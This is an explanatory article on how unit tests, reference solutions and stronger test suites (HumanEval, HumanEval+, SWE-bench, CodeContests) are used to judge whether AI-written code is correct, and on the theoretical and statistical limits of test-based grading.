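# Unit tests and reference implementations as ground truth for code correctness

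## How tests and reference solutions decide whether code is correct

A unit test is a small program that runs another piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers have long written unit tests to catch their own mistakes. Researchers who measure how well AI systems write code also use them to decide whether a program is correct. They record a program as correct if it passes every test in a collection (a test suite) and as incorrect if it fails even one. Sometimes they instead check that the program produces the same output as a second program that somebody already trusts. A label assigned in either way is called test-based ground truth. The label is wrong when an incorrect program passes (a false acceptance) or a valid program fails (a false rejection).

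These labels matter more as people write less of the code themselves. Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not define "contribution" and that the figure comes from its own internal records. Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, which human developers review; the share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

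### A leap-year program and its tests

Testing a program requires a specification of what it should do. The specification may be written down in detail or exist only in a customer's head. For example, a task might be "write a function that tells whether a year is a leap year", where a function is a named piece of code that takes an input and returns an output. The implied specification is the calendar rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year such as 1900 must be divisible by 400.

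Suppose an AI system answers with this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder after division, so the function returns true when the year is divisible by 4 and false otherwise. Here are its results on four tests.

| Year | Right answer | Function's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | true | true | pass |
| 2023 | false | false | pass |
| 2024 | true | true | pass |
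| 1900 | false | true | fail |

The function passes a suite that contains only 2020, 2023 and 2024, so it is labeled "correct", but the test for 1900 shows that it is wrong. A tester could check all 199 years from 1901 to 2099 without finding the fault, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is divisible by 400.

Testers call the source of the right answers the test oracle. In the table, the oracle is a stored answer that a person worked out in advance. An oracle can also be a checking rule. For example, a test of a sorting program can check that the output is in order and holds the same items as the input, without storing the sorted list. Or the oracle can be a reference implementation, a program that people take to be correct. To test a leap-year function, a computer can run it alongside a reference implementation that applies the full rule, feed both thousands of years,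 and look for differences in behaviour, which software engineers call differential testing. A person who judges each output is an oracle too. Any of these oracles can reflect a misunderstanding of the specification. If a tester believes that every fourth year is a leap year, they will store "true" for 1900, and a correct function will fail the test while one with the same mistake passes.

False rejections can also happen when the tester knows the calendar. For example, a function might apply the full rule and stop with the message "Invalid year" when given the year −5, but fail because the suite requires the exact message "Year must be positive". The task never mentioned negative years or error messages. It is underspecified, meaning its description leaves out something the tests require.

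OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that one function accepts a `copy` setting but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. An obvious fix is to make the setting work, but the developers chose to phase it out and warn anyone who used it. The test that decides whether an AI system has solved the task therefore requires a warning in the developers' exact words, including two version numbers. The developers settled on that wording in a discussion the AI system cannot see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve as set.

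Milder vagueness is common in short exercises. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that some task descriptions don't specify which inputs a function must handle or how it should respond to errors. A capable model can then interpret the task differently from whoever wrote the tests.

### Short functions: HumanEval and pass@1

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) of 164 small programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub contains solutions to many published exercises. When a benchmark's tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data, the problem is called contamination.

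For each problem, the AI system receives the first line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, and a short description in English, then writes the rest of the function. One description asks for the sum of all odd numbers in even positions of a list. Its example is the list 5, 8, 7, 1, where the answer is 12 because 5 and 7 are in even positions (programmers count from 0). A grading program runs the function in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that keeps untrusted code from doing damage, and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. Most rely on stored answers, but in four problems, one of which just adds two numbers, the grader draws random inputs and computes the expected answers with the reference solution, as Liu and colleagues note.

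Before that, researchers mostly graded generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, using either exact match or a similarity score such as BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Textual similarity is a poor guide to correctness. Two correct versions of the leap-year rule, one written as a single long condition and the other as several steps, may share hardly a line, while changing one "and" to "or" breaks the function but leaves the text almost the same. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for the output of Codex, their code-writing model, and found that the scores of passing and failing programs overlapped heavily. They used tests to decide which programs were correct, so the comparison depends on those tests. The failing labels are fairly secure, though, because a program that fails a test the reference solution passes must behave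 differently from that solution, however similar their text.

The usual headline score is pass@1, the share of problems that a system solves with a single attempt, averaged over the luck of the draw. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated *n* attempts at each problem (they used 200), counted the number *c* that passed, and computed

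$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[\,1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, all fail. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one passes, and the symbol in front stands for the average over all problems. For *k* = 1 the fraction is (*n* − *c*)/*n*, so the bracket equals *c*/*n*, the proportion of attempts that passed. If a model passes on 50 of 200 attempts at one problem and 150 of 200 at another, its pass@1 over the two is 50%. When evaluators take only one attempt per problem, pass@1 is the percentage of problems on which that attempt passed.

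Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher score depends on being able to pick out a correct attempt from the hundred, and the formula uses the tests to do this. An attempt counts as correct if it passes the tests, so any difference between passing the tests and being correct affects the score.

### Repairs to existing software: SWE-bench

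Most professional programming consists of changing large programs that already exist. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests AI systems on this kind of work with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a message reporting a fault or requesting a feature, and the pull request that resolved it, a developer's proposed change that the project accepted. The pull request contains the repair and new or altered tests. Researchers call the repair the reference patch, or often the gold patch; a patch is a file that lists which lines to add and remove. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair, 438,000 lines on average, and must produce its own patch without seeing the tests.

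Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by running them before and after applying the reference patch. Tests that failed before and passed after are fail-to-pass tests, which check the fix. Tests that passed both times are pass-to-pass tests, which check that the fix has not broken something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. To grade an AI system's patch, the grading program restores the old codebase, adds the developer's tests, applies the patch and runs all the tests. The task counts as solved only if every test of both kinds passes, and a test that does not run counts as a failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix therefore gets the same score as a patch that does not work at all.

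The leap-year function follows this pattern. Someone files an issue saying that 1900 shows up as a leap year. A developer implements the full calendar rule and adds a test for 1900, which becomes the fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and passes on the new. The existing tests for 2020, 2023 and 2024 become pass-to-pass tests. An AI system then submits a patch that treats a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100. All four tests pass and the system gets credit for the task, although its function gives the wrong answer for 2000, which the old code got right.

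A test counts only if the reference patch passes it, although nobody compares the text of that patch with the submitted one. Jimenez and colleagues left out any test that failed after the developer's change, including tests that had passed before it. So a submitted patch has to behave like the developer's patch in everything the tests check, whether or not the issue asked for that behaviour. The tests for breakage come only from the test files that the pull request edited, and a project usually has many others.

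SWE-bench tried to avoid rejecting correct code. It started with 93,139 pull requests, of which 11,407 had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the tests. Of these, 2,294 remained after trial runs. The filtering removed tasks whose tests call a function or class that the reference patch introduced, since a solver could not know its name. It detected these tasks by looking for two kinds of error that Python raises when a name is missing. A test that requires specific wording in a warning raises neither, which is presumably how the scikit-learn task got through.

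In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. With one attempt per task, this percentage is the same as pass@1. Systems have since improved greatly, and the grading method has spread. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) calls the SWE-bench family the de facto standard for work on whole repositories, and *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that cover other programming languages, issues with images, and longer tasks.

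### Why tests became the standard

Researchers use tests largely because they save labor. Two hundred attempts at each of 164 problems make 32,800 programs for one model at one setting, far more than anyone would want to read, but a computer can run their tests without supervision. For SWE-bench, nobody even had to write new tests, because the projects' developers had already written them for their own purposes.

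Test results are also more repeatable than human opinions. The official SWE-bench grading service runs every patch against a fixed snapshot of the project inside a container, a packaged copy of the software environment, so the same patch should get the same result each time. OpenAI reported in 2024 that badly set-up environments could make tests fail regardless of the patch, and it helped the SWE-bench team build the container system to make grading more reliable.

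The alternatives to tests are worse or impractical. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input would be ideal, but Liu and colleagues consider this hard even within a single narrow domain and see no general method for arbitrary problems. Chen and colleagues thought the most convincing argument for tests was that human developers already use them, since projects usually accept new code only if it passes. Developers do rely on tests, but they also commonly read each other's code.

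However, reviewers who judge code by reading it can be persuaded by code that is wrong. The two-line leap-year function is short and clean, and it follows the rule as most people remember it. Plenty of reviewers would approve it, and more would if it came with a confident explanation. Running it on 1900 gives the wrong answer regardless of the explanation. This is a strong reason to use test results as the answer key in oversight experiments, where an overseer (the person, model or team judging AI-written code) may see code that is both wrong and persuasive.

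## What passing a test suite can and cannot prove

One wrong answer, for 1900, shows that the two-line leap-year function has a fault, but no number of right answers for other years shows that it has none. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) states the general rule that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that a program has none.

His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit binary numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, the computer would have needed more than 10,000 years to try them all. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second could finish in about seven months. But for the 64-bit numbers that computers now routinely handle, the same processor would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of the possible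 multiplications, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need all of them to be right.

Dijkstra's remark applies to a black box, a mechanism that the tester cannot look inside. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he argued that the way to overcome this limit is to study the internal structure and reason that if certain cases work, all the others must. For example, a leap-year function that uses the year only to find remainders after division by 4, 100 and 400 must repeat its answers every 400 years, and the calendar's leap years repeat on the same cycle. Someone who has read the code and noticed this can test 400 consecutive years and be sure about every other year. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can also try every input if a function has only a finite set of them.

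### When a test set would be conclusive

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, asked what would have to be true for a pass to prove a program correct. They considered criteria, meaning rules for choosing a test set, such as "include at least one century year". Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, summarize the two properties that a criterion needs:

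- It is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict on the program.
- It is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that satisfies it reveals the error.

When a test selection criterion is both valid and reliable, passing one test set that meets it proves the program correct. If the program were wrong, some test set meeting the criterion would expose the error, by validity. By reliability, every such set would expose it, including the one the program passed, which is a contradiction.

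Gargantini's lecture slides, *Testing e verifica del sw*, give the example of a function that should double a number but squares it instead. The results agree only for 0 and 2. A criterion that allows any selection from 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is valid, because the set {1} exposes the fault, but unreliable, because {0, 2} misses it. A criterion that requires at least one number of 3 or more is both valid and reliable, but the tester can only know this after working out what the fault is. If the function went wrong only for negative numbers, the set {3} would satisfy the same criterion and miss the fault.

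Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no procedure can construct, for every program, a conclusive test set, meaning one that the program passes only if it is correct. Such a set always exists, since a single failing input is enough if the program is wrong and any set will do if it is right. The difficulty is finding the set without already knowing whether the program is right.

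It's easy to see why no fixed suite can do the job when the possible inputs are endless. Somebody can always write a program that stores the suite's answers and returns nonsense for everything else. A procedure that reads the program first and tailors a suite to it runs into the halting problem, Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. One way to see the connection is this:

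1. Take any program Q. Write a function P that accepts a whole number *x*, runs Q for *x* steps, and returns 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 if it has not.
2. Let the specification of P be "always return 0". P meets this specification exactly when Q never stops.
3. P itself always finishes, so a computer can run any finite set of tests on it.
4. If the procedure could produce a conclusive finite suite for P, running that suite would reveal whether Q ever stops. This would work for every Q, which Turing showed to be impossible.

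Tests can prove more if the tester can narrow down what the program might be. A report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), proves that a finite test set can settle whether two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite collection, and that the expected number of tests grows no faster than the logarithm of the collection's size. For example, suppose a leap-year function must follow one of three rules: every fourth year, every fourth year except centuries, or the full calendar rule. Testing it on 1900 and 2000 is enough to tell which rule it follows. But for most AI-written code, nobody has a list of all the programs the system might have written.

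### The oracle problem

So far we have assumed that the tester knows the right answer to every test. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) describe the test oracle problem, which is the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong, and consider it less well solved than generating inputs. They judge oracles against an ideal one that always gives the right answer, which they call the "ground truth". Except in trivial cases, they say, nobody can know it. People who evaluate AI-written code use the same phrase for the labels that actual tests produce, which are a much weaker standard.

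An oracle is *sound* if it accepts only behaviour that the ideal oracle would accept, and *complete* if it accepts all such behaviour. An unsound oracle can cause false acceptances, and an incomplete one can cause false rejections. A wrong program can also pass when every stored answer is right, if no test uses an input on which it fails. Adding tests helps with that problem but doesn't correct wrong answers in existing tests.

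Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317, used a formal specification. Another 245 derived the oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between outputs. For example, a leap-year function must give the same answer for any year and the year 400 years later, and a computer can check this without being given any correct answers. But the two-line function also passes this check for every year. A further 76 relied on failures that are obvious under any specification, such as crashes, and 56 dealt with having no automated oracle, in which case a person usually has to check the output.

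Sometimes a person can't tell whether the output is right either. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker discussed programs for which no oracle exists or for which finding the right output is too hard in practice. Some programs exist to compute an answer nobody knows, and others produce more output than anyone could check. One remedy she considered is to compare the program's output with that of a second, separately written program, known as a pseudo-oracle. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* goes further and treats oracles in general as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

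### What a run of passes implies about the failure rate

Even without certainty, a tester with a good oracle can estimate how often a program fails. Let θ (theta) be its failure rate, the chance that it gives a wrong answer on an input drawn at random from those it will meet in real use. The program passes one such test with probability 1 − θ. If the tester draws *n* inputs independently, the chance of passing all of them is

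$$P(\text{pass all } n) = (1-\theta)^n$$

Now suppose that the program has passed all *n*. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting $(1-\theta)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for θ gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

$$\theta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Random tests passed | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
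|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 764 | 0.39% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

HumanEval averages fewer than ten tests per problem, while HumanEval+, a version with stronger tests, averages about 764. If a program passes *n* tests drawn at random from the inputs it will meet in use, and *n* is more than a few dozen, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion runs, a program would have to pass about three billion such tests. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

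The 95% means that a program whose failure rate is above the limit would pass less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a program that passed is below the limit, which also depends on how common bad programs were to begin with. A program below the limit may still be wrong. The two-line leap-year function fails on three years in 400, a rate of 0.75% if all years are equally likely. It passes ten random tests about 93% of the time, and 764 tests only about 0.3% of the time.

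If the tester draws years only from 1901 to 2099, however, the function never fails. Such a test may be adequate for software that schedules next month's meetings but useless for software that dates old manuscripts. The limit holds only for the kind of input the tester sampled. Zhu and colleagues call random testing "representative" when the inputs follow the same distribution as real use.

Benchmark tests are seldom such a sample, so the table guarantees nothing about programs that pass HumanEval. A benchmark's suite can be stronger or weaker than its size suggests. A tester who knows the calendar can pick 1900 and catch with one test a fault that ten random years usually miss. But 2020 and 2024 check almost the same thing, and a suite full of such near-duplicates is weak for its size.

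### Choosing a program because it passed

The calculation also assumes that the tester picked the program before seeing the results, but people who use AI systems to write code often generate several programs and keep one that passes.

Take a wrong program with a failure rate of 10%. It passes ten random tests with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, about 35%. Now take ten such programs that fail independently of one another. The chance that at least one passes is

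$$1-(1-0.9^{10})^{10} \approx 98.6\%$$

So a developer who keeps whichever program passes will nearly always end up with a wrong program that passed every test. More attempts also make it likelier that worse programs pass. A program that fails on 30% of inputs has only a 2.8% chance of passing ten random tests, but among a hundred independent programs of that quality, there is a 94% chance that at least one passes. This matters for scores such as Codex's 70.2% on HumanEval with a hundred attempts per problem, although those tests are not random and attempts by one model are not independent.

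A tester can allow for selection by dividing the 0.05 in the formula by 10, which gives a limit that holds for all ten programs at once. After ten passes, this raises the limit on the failure rate from 26% to 41%. The cleaner method is to choose a program first and then run it on fresh random tests. Neither method is enough for a system that keeps editing its code in response to test results, because it is hard to count how many programs the system has in effect tried.

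How often a passing program is wrong also depends on the mix of programs tested. Suppose half of a system's programs are correct and the other half fail on 10% of inputs. About 26% of the programs that pass ten random tests will be wrong. If only one program in ten is correct and the rest fail at the same rate, that figure rises to about 76%. The same suite can therefore give fairly reliable labels for a strong system and poor ones for a weak system.

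### Code coverage and mutation testing

Since the tests in most suites are not random samples, engineers need other ways to judge a suite. The most common is code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. Statement coverage counts the statements that run, branch coverage counts the directions the program takes at decision points, and path coverage counts complete routes from entry to exit.

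A test suite can reach 100% statement coverage of the two-line leap-year function and still miss its fault. The function's body is a single statement, so one test of 2024 covers it, but the century rule is missing, and statement coverage doesn't measure missing code. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that exercising every statement, predicate (a true-or-false condition in the code) or path is usually not enough.

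Mutation testing measures more directly whether a suite detects faults. A tool makes mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain a small deliberate fault, and runs the suite on them. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test gives a different result for it than for the original. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants killed, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original.

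Here are some mutants of a correct leap-year function, whose rule is `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`.

| Change | 2020, 2023 and 2024 | With 1900 added | With 2000 added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace `and` with `or` | killed | killed | killed |
| Replace `4` with `5` | killed | killed | killed |
| Delete the part in parentheses | survives | killed | killed |
| Replace `400` with `300` | survives | survives | killed |
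| Mutation score | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Replacing `400` with `16` would produce a mutant that no test can kill, because a year divisible by both 100 and 16 is always divisible by 400. Tools cannot always recognize such equivalent mutants, so people often have to identify them by hand.

The case for mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write code that is correct or close to it, so tests that catch small deviations from a correct program will catch most of the likely faults. This seems reasonable for slips such as a wrong number, but less so when an AI system misreads the task, because the resulting code may be far from any correct program.

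In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs to measure how well coverage predicts fault detection. Suites with higher coverage caught more faults, but mostly because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. The faults were mutants, though, so the results apply to real faults only if mutants resemble them.

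In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues studied 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. They found that test suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults, even after controlling for coverage. For 73% of the faults, tests that detected the real fault also killed additional mutants of the common kinds. The remaining 27% included faults, such as a wrong algorithm, that small changes to the code don't imitate.

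Papadakis, Shin and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). Using real faults in large C and Java programs, they found only weak correlations between mutation score and fault detection after controlling for suite size. Even so, the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. Together, the three studies suggest that low scores are more useful than high ones. Unexecuted code and surviving mutants show specific things a suite fails to check, but a high score is a poor basis for estimating how many wrong programs will pass.

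### Independent programs that fail together

Another way to gain confidence is to have several people write the same program and compare the results. Engineers call this N-version programming when the programs run side by side and vote on each answer. With three versions, the majority is right whenever no more than one fails on a given input, so the method depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

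Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption in the mid-1980s. Graduate and senior undergraduate students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed tests on 200 typical inputs. They then ran all 27 on one million inputs and compared the outputs with those of another version that they had already tested heavily.

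The versions were very good individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, which is consistent with the upper limit of 1.5% that the formula above gives after 200 passes. Still, the other 21 had faults, although every version had passed its 200 tests. Two or more versions failed on the same input for 1,255 of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened for only about 125.

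Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption at the 99% confidence level, but only "for the particular problem" they had set, a caveat that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog. One experiment with student programmers can't show how large the effect is elsewhere. But the likely cause is quite general. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers working separately can get the same ones wrong.

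Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence that both are right if they share a fault. Two programs that each fail on 1% of inputs will both fail on one input in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but may both fail on nearly 1% if they share a fault. Comparing their outputs still catches the error when their wrong answers differ. When the answer is just yes or no, two wrong answers must match. For example, two functions that treat every fourth year as a leap year agree on every year, including years such as 1900 that both get wrong.

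AI systems have made it easier to produce extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. Programs from one model, or from models with similar training data, seem more likely to share mistakes than programs written by 27 students at two universities. Assuming that the generated programs fail independently is unjustified without measurements.

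### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof is an argument, in a language precise enough for a computer to check, that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. Such a proof is possible despite Howden's result that no testing procedure can be conclusive for all programs, because a proof only has to work for one program. Dijkstra's answer to the limits of testing was proof, but he found even simple proofs laborious. After proving that a short loop finds the first item with a given property, he admitted that "the pomp and length" of the argument infuriated him, and he thought it impractical to demand such a proof for every simple loop.

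AI systems are reducing the work of proving programs correct. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met those specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in proof checker automates much of the work, and on 27% in Lean, where the programmer usually has to supply more of the proof.

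However, a proof only shows that the program matches the specification. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. The rule "a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4" is also a valid formal specification, and the two-line function provably satisfies it. The proof also relies on things outside the program, including the compiler (which translates the program into machine instructions) and the hardware. Donald Knuth once warned readers about some code of his that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it" (quoted in University of Washington teaching slides on testing, 2014).

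Errors in specifications are a practical problem when an AI system writes both the specification and the code. *VERINA* (2025), by Ye, Yan and colleagues, is a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean that grades a model's code, specification and proof separately. A specification counts as sound if it rules out wrong outputs and complete if it allows all the right ones. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification for only about half of the tasks. Newer models may well do better, but a proof checker cannot detect that a specification is wrong. *VERINA* detects this by comparing the model's specification with a reference written by hand, and does much of the checking by running test cases.

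## Grading the same programs again with more tests

Researchers can find out how many wrong programs a benchmark has accepted by keeping the programs, adding tests to the existing suite to catch more errors, and counting how many passes turn into failures. Since the programs stay the same, any change in the score comes from the tests rather than from the model's luck when it wrote the programs. Adding the year 1900 to the tests for the two-line leap-year function applies the same idea on a small scale.

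Suppose *N* programs passed the old suite and *R* of them fail the strengthened one. It is tempting to read *R*/*N* as the share of passing programs that were wrong. But a new test may be faulty or too strict and reject valid programs. Call the number of such false rejections *F*. The strengthened suite may also still miss some wrong programs. Call their number *M*. The number of wrong programs among the *N* is then

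$$W = R - F + M$$

Studies that grade the same programs again with more tests report how many programs the added tests reject. Some of the rejected programs may be correct, and a person has to judge which ones are. Wrong programs that pass all the available tests are even harder to count. If every rejected program is really wrong, the share rejected is a minimum for the share of wrong programs. If the tests reject more correct programs than they miss wrong ones, the share rejected is too high.

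### HumanEval+: from ten tests per problem to hundreds

Liu and colleagues applied this design to HumanEval in 2023 with a tool called EvalPlus, which adds tests to an existing benchmark. The models they graded are long out of date, but later studies build on the method. It has five steps:

1. *Seed inputs.* They showed ChatGPT the reference solution to a problem and a few existing test inputs, then asked it for inputs that would be hard to handle. This gave about 30 seeds per problem.
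2. *Type-aware mutation.* ChatGPT was too slow and expensive to write thousands of inputs, so a program made small changes to the seeds instead. It added 1 to a whole number or subtracted 1, removed or repeated an item in a list, or cut a piece out of a string. A list of numbers stayed a list of numbers. (Unlike in mutation testing, the changes are to the inputs and not to the program.) The target was 1,000 new inputs per problem within an hour.
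3. *Contracts.* For 83 of the 164 problems, they wrote down conditions that an input must meet, such as `n > 0`, and threw away inputs that broke them. Otherwise a program could fail for mishandling an input that it never had to handle.
4. *Comparison with a reference.* They graded each AI-written program by differential testing against a reference solution. They had first rewritten the reference solutions, because more than 10% of HumanEval's own were defective.
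5. *Reduction.* As an option for people who want faster grading, they picked out a small set of tests that catches nearly as much as the full set.

The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. (The 9.6 is higher than the 7.7 that Chen and colleagues reported, presumably because it counts every random input in the four problems that use them.)

HumanEval problem 58 shows what the extra tests can catch. It asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the items they share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's answer found the shared items and put them in order, but then converted the result to a set, a Python collection that does not keep its items in order. This function has the same fault:

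```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

Small numbers usually hide the fault. In the standard version of Python, a small set has eight slots, and a small whole number goes into the slot given by its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4 and come out in order, so the function passes HumanEval's test on the lists [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4]. HumanEval+ tests it on two copies of [6, 8, 1]. The number 8 has remainder 0 and goes into slot 0, so the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8]. This rejection is correct because the task description asks for sorted output.

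GPT-4, the strongest of the 26 models tested, fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. With one program per problem, 145 programs passed the original tests and 125 passed the strengthened ones. The score fell by 12.2 percentage points, but the strengthened tests rejected 13.8% of the passing programs (*R*/*N* = 20/145). The gap between these two figures grows as scores get lower. If a model falls from 20% to 10%, it loses 10 points, but the strengthened tests have rejected half of its passing programs.

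Liu and colleagues found that weak tests inflated some models' scores more than others, which affected how the models ranked. ChatGPT scored at least as well as two models with published weights, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, on the original HumanEval tests, but both overtook it on HumanEval+. These scores came from greedy decoding, in which a model builds its program by always choosing the most likely next piece of text. The paper also reports pass@1 for programs sampled at random from each model, and those scores don't show the same change in ranking.

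| Model | Greedy: HumanEval | Greedy: HumanEval+ | Random: HumanEval | Random: HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |

With random sampling, Phind ranks above ChatGPT and ChatGPT above WizardCoder on both suites. With greedy decoding, WizardCoder leads ChatGPT on HumanEval+ by only two problems out of 164. The greedy ranking did change for the programs that Liu and colleagues graded, but this is weak evidence about which model was better at programming.

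The reduction step produced perhaps the most useful result in the paper. Each row below shows GPT-4's score on a suite of the original tests plus just enough new ones to preserve some property of the full suite.

| Property kept | Tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original HumanEval) | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Mutants killed | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Other models' wrong programs caught | 13.8 | 78.7% |
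| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Everything (full HumanEval+) | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Two extra tests per problem, chosen to preserve branch coverage, exposed only about a fifth of the failures that the full suite found in GPT-4's programs. About four extra tests, chosen because they had caught wrong programs by other models, exposed about four fifths. This agrees with the evidence that coverage poorly predicts how many faults a suite will find. It also suggests that different models make many of the same mistakes, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. The last 748 tests per problem caught only three more of GPT-4's wrong programs.

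*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined KernelBench, which asks AI systems to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. KernelBench compares each kernel with a reference on automatically generated inputs. The paper found that these inputs were too limited and that the benchmark overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. It gives the example of relu, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the tests used only negative numbers, a program that always returns 0 would pass.

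### Contest problems and the trouble with invalid tests

In a programming contest, people write programs to solve puzzle-like problems, and a website runs each program on hidden tests. A program passes only if it gives the right answers within a time limit. Contest sites publish their problems and large numbers of past submissions but mostly keep the tests private, so researchers who turn contest problems into a benchmark have to make their own tests.

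Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) reported in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed every test in existing datasets were wrong. Weak tests are especially misleading for a system like AlphaCode, their code-writing system, which generates a very large number of programs for each problem and submits a few of them.

Li and colleagues cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4% in their own dataset, CodeContests. They made small random changes to the inputs of existing tests and kept a changed input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also removed problems whose tests were still inadequate.

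Agreement among 30 correct solutions is good evidence about the right output, but it does not show that the input was allowed. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem in which a program must order a list of tasks so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Such an order is guaranteed to exist, but a careless change to a test input can make two tasks depend on each other, which leaves no right answer. A correct program may do anything with such an input, including crash. Wang and colleagues examined CodeContests and found that invalid tests like this were one of the main reasons for wrong verdicts. Human problem-setters occasionally make the same mistake. One problem in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, had an incorrect test.

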